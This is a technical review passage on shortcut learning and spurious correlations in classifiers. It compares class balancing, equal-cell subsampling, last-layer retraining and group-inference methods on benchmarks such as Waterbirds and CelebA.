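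### Shortcuts when core features determine the label

Trained networks often use the background even when the core features always identify the class and a model could therefore fit the data without memorising anything. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identify two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

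Geometric skew comes from the number of different examples in each cell. In experiments with handwritten digits, the researchers found that a linear classifier needs larger parameters to achieve a margin of 1 on more examples. Let A be the size of the parameters needed to classify all examples by core features alone, and B the size needed for just those with an unusual background. Since B is smaller than A, the max-margin classifier can save on size by using the background for the usual examples and the core features for the rest. If the background is coded as ±1, its coefficient v satisfies

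1 − 2√(B/A) ≤ v ≤ A/B − 1

If B is 4% of A, v is at least 0.6. Replacing a background that suits the bird with one that does not then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies an example that had a margin of 1. If A and B are equal, the upper limit is zero and the classifier does not rely on the background.

Statistical skew comes from how often training uses each kind of example. Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the more common kind has more influence and the classifier starts to rely on the background. Later training corrects this very slowly. Suppose the background matches the label with probability p. Even without geometric skew, the background's contribution to the score, relative to that of the core features, has an upper bound proportional to

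log [p/(1−p)] / log t

where t is the training time. Halving the bound requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. If the classes are equally common and p is the same in both, the numerator is half the logarithm of the odds ratio between label and background.

To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of usual and unusual images, then copied the usual ones until they outnumbered the unusual ones ten to one. Copying does not change the geometry of the data, but the networks trained with the copies relied more on the confounder.

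The same reasoning applies to copying or upweighting unusual images to balance the cells. This brings p to one half in the weighted data and removes the statistical skew, but the geometric skew remains because there are still many more distinct usual images than unusual ones. **A classifier may therefore use the confounder even when the weights make label and confounder exactly independent in the sample.** Equal-cell subsampling reduces both kinds of skew because it equalises the number of distinct images in each cell.

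*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even in a model with fewer parameters than examples. The simulated data had 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature was the label itself, another was a confounder that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The confounder's values were ten times as large as the label feature's, so a classifier could use it with a small coefficient. The two classes were about equally common, as were the two groups, so balancing either would have changed almost nothing.

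Logistic regression classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the confounder matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the confounder to classify the usual examples and noise to memorise the rest. Puli and colleagues note that weighting gives the same max-margin classifier as ordinary training. Subsampling gives a different one, which may rely less on the confounder but is more likely to overfit the smaller dataset.

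One proposal is to encourage similar margins on all examples, since a classifier that relies on the confounder has larger margins on examples where the confounder and label are paired as usual. Penalizing the squared score, one way to do this, raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. These figures are averages of only two runs, and the CelebA baseline varied a great deal between them. The method assumes that the core features determine the label, which is less plausible for toxic comments than for birds.

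### Worst-group accuracy can rise and then collapse

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* tests class balancing in pre-trained networks that were trained further until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. With class resampling or class weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments first improved and then collapsed, ending no better than without class balancing.

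The researchers believe that the networks overfit the rare group within the rare class, such as blond men. Class resampling draws each blond person 5.7 times as often as each person who is not blond, so the network sees the same 1,387 portraits of blond men repeatedly. They did not test this explanation separately from the gradual fading of the loss weights' effect, which would also return accuracy to the level of ordinary training. The two can occur together, because once a network has memorised the portraits of blond men, its loss on them is small and the weights have little effect.

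Class subsampling avoids this repetition, and it worked best on CelebA, where the common class has plenty of both men and women. It did harm on Waterbirds because the common class, landbirds, includes few birds on water. Cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 reduces the number on water from 184 to about 56, so the network has fewer examples showing that water does not always mean a waterbird.

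The researchers therefore propose mixture balancing, which combines the two methods. It discards random examples of the common class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2 to 1, then resamples the rest so that both classes appear equally often in training. With a 2 to 1 ratio on Waterbirds, the method keeps 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of them on water, and draws each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird.

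Mixture balancing was the best of the class-balancing methods on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above the 79.9% from resampling alone. On CivilComments, a mixture with a ratio of 3 to 1 was best, at 77.6%. On CelebA, the mixture greatly reduced the collapse in worst-group accuracy, but plain subsampling was still better, at 74.1%. Because mixture balancing uses only class weights and class subsampling, on average it leaves the odds ratio between label and confounder unchanged.

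Removing the association between class and confounder does not prevent the collapse in worst-group accuracy. When Hill and colleagues balanced the cells, worst-group accuracy still fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, with both resampling and loss weights. Loss weights also caused a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds. Subsampling the cells to equal size worked well on Waterbirds, where subsampling the classes had done harm.

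In CelebA, equal-cell resampling draws each image of a blond man about 29 times per epoch, or nearly 600 times in 20 epochs, so overfitting is a natural explanation. Overfitting is a less obvious explanation for CivilComments, where even the smallest cell has 12,731 comments. Mislabelled or ambiguous examples may contribute there. Hill and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights amplify noise in the rare cells of MultiNLI.

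### Choosing a method and when to stop

If confounder labels are available and a pre-trained network can fit all the training data, equal-cell subsampling is a sensible first choice. It removes the association between class and confounder without relying on weights whose effect may fade. The main risk is having too little data, because the smallest cell limits the size of the whole dataset. If only class labels are available, class subsampling is reasonable when the common class is unlikely to contain a rare cell. Otherwise, mixture balancing is safer.

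Loss weights and resampling can still work if training stops early enough. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. In practice, this means selecting the epoch at which the network has the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which again requires confounder labels.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the confounder and its test loss on data like the training data. Choosing the model with the lowest average validation loss can therefore favour one that uses the confounder.

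The learning rate and the strength of the L2 penalty need the same care. Puli and colleagues found that varying these two settings changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best network came from epoch 13 of a run with large values for both, and its losses on usual and unusual examples were similar. A comparison of balancing methods that uses one fixed set of training settings may therefore mostly reflect which method those settings suit.

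Weights have the advantage when the model is too simple to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this case for class imbalance, without a confounder. For last-layer retraining with normally distributed features and a squared loss, they derive the weight on the rare class that makes the error equal in both classes. Their formula simplifies to

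(2n₀ − d) / (2n₁ − d)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of common and rare examples and d is the number of features. With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, the weight is 7, compared with 4 from the usual ratio of class sizes. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the error in each class is 5.5%. Subsampling to 200 examples of each class gives 9.1%, because it discards 600 useful examples.

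The choice between weights of 4 and 7 matters less in this example. The worst-class error is 5.7% for a weight of 4 and 5.5% for a weight of 7 under Stromberg and colleagues' equations, although they describe the larger weight as much better. The larger weight equalises the two classes' errors mainly by raising the error on the common class from 4.1% to 5.5%. If the number of features is at least twice the number of rare examples, no finite weight makes the errors equal.

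## What can be done with few or no confounder labels

Joint balancing requires a confounder label for every training example. In CelebA, that means 162,770 gender labels. A team without these labels usually balances only the classes. Some methods need confounder labels for only a small part of the data, and others try to infer the cells without any.

### Refitting the last layer on a small labelled set

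Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a method called deep feature reweighting. An engineer first trains a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data, then discards its last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. The engineer fits a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers in each cell, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

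The labelled set used to refit the last layer can be small. CelebA's validation data contain 182 blond men, so a set with equal numbers of each combination of hair colour (blond or not) and gender has 728 portraits. If the hair colours are already known, assembling this set takes about 3,400 gender labels, mostly because finding the blond men means checking all 3,056 blond portraits. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which uses confounder labels for the whole training set, reached 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds.

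With the refitted last layer, a correlation shift can change the overall error by at most 7.1 percentage points on Waterbirds and 11.7 on CelebA.

Whether the method works depends on the features. Suppose they consist of a part a(C) that depends only on the core features and a part b(S) that depends only on the confounder features. The last layer then computes the score

u·a(C) + v·b(S) + k

Under the anti-causal graph, S is independent of both C and Y in equal-cell data. The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality

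E[loss(u·a(C) + v·b(S) + k)] ≥ E[loss(u·a(C) + v·E[b(S)] + k)]

The confounder part on the right is a constant, so the best last layer does not use the confounder. This step fails with class-balanced data because the average of b(S) differs between the classes.

The features must therefore still contain the core information in a form that a weighted sum can separate from the confounder. The core information and the confounder can share neurons, because the last layer can undo a linear mixture. But the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded, and it cannot always separate the two when a feature depends on both the label and the confounder.

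Ordinary training often produces suitable features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the same grey-background images. They also found that the class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, consistent with the assumption in the argument above.

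The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may already have had good features for birds. In another experiment, the researchers joined an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the harder images were other digits or clothing, but not if they were cars and trucks.

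*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) addresses discarded information by fitting the new classifier on features selected from all layers. The paper reports significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Refitting with class labels alone

LaBonte and colleagues tried the same procedure without confounder labels, balancing only the classes in the held-out data. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for several ways of balancing that data. Its first row gives the odds ratio in the validation data they drew on, calculated from their cell counts. For MultiNLI, the odds ratio compares contradictions with entailments.

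| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio in the validation data | 1.0 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Class-balanced training, no refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer refitted, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer refitted, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer refitted, cells balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

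On Waterbirds, class balancing does almost as well as equal-cell balancing, but only because the validation images already have half of each class on each background, so balancing the classes also makes the cells equal. On CelebA, which is a fairer test, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 32 points, as we would expect from lowering the threshold for a rare class, but left it 13 points below equal-cell balancing. The classes in MultiNLI were already even, so balancing them made no difference.

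In another of their experiments, worst-group accuracy improved even though the association remained. They started with the same number of examples in every cell, then replaced some examples from the worst cells with others of the same class. For CelebA, keeping a quarter of the blond men gave 23 blond men, 161 blond women, and 92 people in each of the other cells, which is an odds ratio of 7. Averaged across the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-cell examples still gave 67% of the improvement over ordinary training that equal cells gave.

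LaBonte and colleagues also tried holding back 5% of the original data, training on the rest with class balancing, and then refitting the last layer on the held-back part. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 percentage points over class-balanced training on all the data, and it needed no extra labels, even for choosing settings. They could not explain the improvement, since both parts of the data had the same imbalance between cells.

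### Testing the free lunch

In training of normal length, Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence for their initial suspicion that the features of each class are squeezed towards a single point, determined mostly by the larger cells. The spread of the features was of a similar order in the training and held-out data. If the training features had collapsed, held-out examples would not have been squeezed in the same way, so refitting on them might have given a less biased classifier.

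The balance of the cells explained the results better. In the experiment with different cell ratios, refitting helped only when the held-out set had better-balanced cells than the training set, except on MultiNLI. For a fair comparison, the networks without refitting also trained on the held-out examples.

Worst-group accuracy after refitting was also similar to that of ordinary training on data with the same cell ratio. The average correlation between the two was 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence than these correlations, which cover only five cell ratios and include one of 0.35 on CelebA.

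On the benchmarks' natural mixtures, refitting without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain that LaBonte and colleagues reported from refitting to a weak baseline, which used class resampling during the main training. Such resampling can make worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting only the last layer avoids that collapse, so it can repair the damage with little computation. A few combinations of balancing methods still did better with refitting than any network without it, and the choice of held-out examples may matter in those cases.

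Hill and colleagues see class balancing as partial cell balancing, which explains why refitting with class labels alone can help. But class balancing doesn't change the ratio of men to women among blond people, so using gender can still help the new last layer predict hair color, whatever its worst-group accuracy.

### Inferring the cells from mistakes

A network that relies on the background will tend to misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes can help infer the missing confounder labels. This requires an assumption about which features the network has learned. For example, in a dataset of coloured digits, the images and labels alone do not show whether the task is to recognise the digits or their colours. A method that treats the easier feature as the confounder will fail when that feature is the one the classifier should use.

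Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the data and refit its last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

β_y × exp(−γp̂)

Here p̂ is the probability that the first network gave the correct class, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. γ controls how much extra weight examples with a low p̂ get. At γ = 0 the method is class-balanced refitting. At γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.01 gets about 75 times the weight of an example from the same class with p̂ = 0.99. The examples must be held out because a network that has fitted its training data gives nearly every training example a high p̂.

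On Waterbirds, setting γ to 4.4 gave the four cells 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which reduced the odds ratio from 359 to about 1.5. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, close to the 92.9% achieved by deep feature reweighting.

However, an odds ratio near 1 means less with error-based weights than with joint balancing. Joint weights are the same for every image in a cell, so they don't change the distribution of core features within it. Error-based weights give more weight to the images in each cell that the network found hardest. In the earlier example, feet match the label for 80% of birds and backgrounds for 90%. Suppose p̂ comes from the best predictor on the unbalanced data. With γ = 3.62, bird and background are independent in the weighted data, but the share of waterbirds with webbed feet, originally 80% on both backgrounds, falls to 40% on water and 72% on land. The best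 predictor on the weighted data calls every bird on water a waterbird.

**When weights depend on the image as well as its cell, making the label and confounder independent does not guarantee invariance.** The distortion is large in this example because a fifth of the birds have misleading feet. It should be smaller for photographs where the bird is easy to recognise.

The method did less well on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 82.0%, compared with about 86% when the researchers used the true cells. No value of γ brought the cells close to equal weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a separate network to find the best possible weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not equalise the cells either. Blond men and blond women with the same predictions get the same weight, so the two cells can have equal total weight only if, for some predictions,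 there are at least as many blond men as blond women.

They also chose γ and the other main settings using validation data with confounder labels. In a test without tuning, γ = 2 gave worst-group accuracies of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while γ = 8 gave 84.1% and 61.0%. Both settings improved on ordinary training, but a team without confounder labels could not directly tell which was better for its data.

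LaBonte and colleagues instead select the examples on which the final network disagrees most with a version from earlier in training. Refitting on these gave 83.9% on CelebA, ten points higher than class-balanced refitting on all the held-out data. Random selection averaged 80.2%, though its results varied much more between runs, so finding the rare cells may explain only part of the gain. This method also used confounder labels to choose its settings.

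### What wrong inferences cost

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses no confounder labels at any stage. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the trained network's prediction changes, on the theory that the network has memorised fine details of the unusual images. It then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and trains a new network with equal weight on the four sets.

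In Waterbirds, the blur flagged about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, but also 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Birds on their usual backgrounds are so common that they made up 63% of the flagged images. The table gives Kumar's test accuracies, followed by two figures calculated from the results. The last row is the difference between the highest and lowest overall error that a correlation shift could produce if class frequencies stayed the same as in the training data.

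| | Ordinary training | Inferred cells | True cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Odds ratio in the weighted training data | 359 | 13 | 1 |
| Range of overall error | 25.2 points | 15.8 points | 6.9 points |

Rebalancing with the inferred cells gave 82% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that the true cells gave, but only about half of the reduction in the range of error. Worst-group accuracy therefore overstates how close the method comes to joint balancing. Even in the rebalanced data, the type of bird could be predicted from the background alone 78% of the time.

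False alarms hurt invariance more than missed birds on unusual backgrounds did, although Kumar considers false alarms fairly harmless because they only give extra weight to some ordinary images. Without the false alarms, the odds ratio in the weighted data would have been about 0.9. With the same false alarms but no missed birds, it would have been about 8.8. The 255 or so flagged landbirds on land take up most of the weight intended for the 130 landbirds on water. These results come from a single run on one dataset, so the accuracies are uncertain.

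Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how often mistakes point to the right examples. Suppose the confounder matches the label with probability ρ, and the network's prediction follows the confounder except in a fraction ε of cases. The share of mistakes that come from unusual cells is

(1−ε)(1−ρ) / [ερ + (1−ε)(1−ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 72% of the mistakes come from the unusual cells. If ε rises to 0.10, this share falls to 32%, because there are so many usual examples that a 10% error rate among them produces more mistakes than the unusual cells do.

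One method splits each class into the examples the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, gives each part its own output, and retrains the network. It can repeat these steps. The output with the highest score determines the predicted class. The method chooses its settings without confounder labels, using accuracy in the groups it has inferred. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training.

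These results are strong for a method without confounder labels, but with 86.1% accuracy in the worst cell, the overall error can still vary by up to 13.9 points. The inferred groups were also less accurate on CelebA. The output for difficult blond portraits received 73.3% of the blond men, but the output for easy ones received only 74.2% of the blond women. Blond women are 16.5 times as common as blond men, so even a modest share of them could outnumber the men among the difficult portraits. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that the method fails to isolate rare cells whose features are easy to learn.

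Clustering has its own blind spot. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for examples whose features lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. They analyse a model with two balanced classes in which the core feature is ±1, the confounder feature is ±B, and the two agree with probability ρ. An unusual example lies closer to the wrong class average only if

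(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

If ρ is 0.95, B only has to exceed 1.05, but if ρ is 0.6, it has to exceed 2.24, so the method can miss a weaker association entirely. When the condition holds, the two parts of each class match the true cells, and weighting their averages equally removes the association from the class average. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training.

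*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the features of a class-balanced training sample, without inferring cells, until a last layer fitted to them does well on the hardest validation examples in each class. An example can also be hard because it is ambiguous or mislabelled, and Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels. Good performance on the hardest examples does not show that the error is the same for each value of the confounder.

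### How to use a few labels

A small set of confounder labels can be used to tune a method's settings or to fit the last layer directly. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer, since most competing methods already use such labels for tuning. Qiu and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the number of labels. With five labelled validation images from Waterbirds, their method came close to its best result, while deep feature reweighting, which fits the last layer, overfitted and did worse than ordinary training. On CelebA, deep feature reweighting did better once enough labels were available. It therefore makes sense to use a handful of labels to tune a method that infers the cells, and to refit the last layer when every cell has a hundred or more.

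Some confounder labels should be kept for testing, because without them nobody can measure the risk in each cell or tell whether a classifier is invariant. With 100 test examples in a cell and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is four percentage points. A sample of that size would be enough to detect the 17-point gap between landbirds on land and on water that remained with Kumar's inferred cells, but not a five-point gap.
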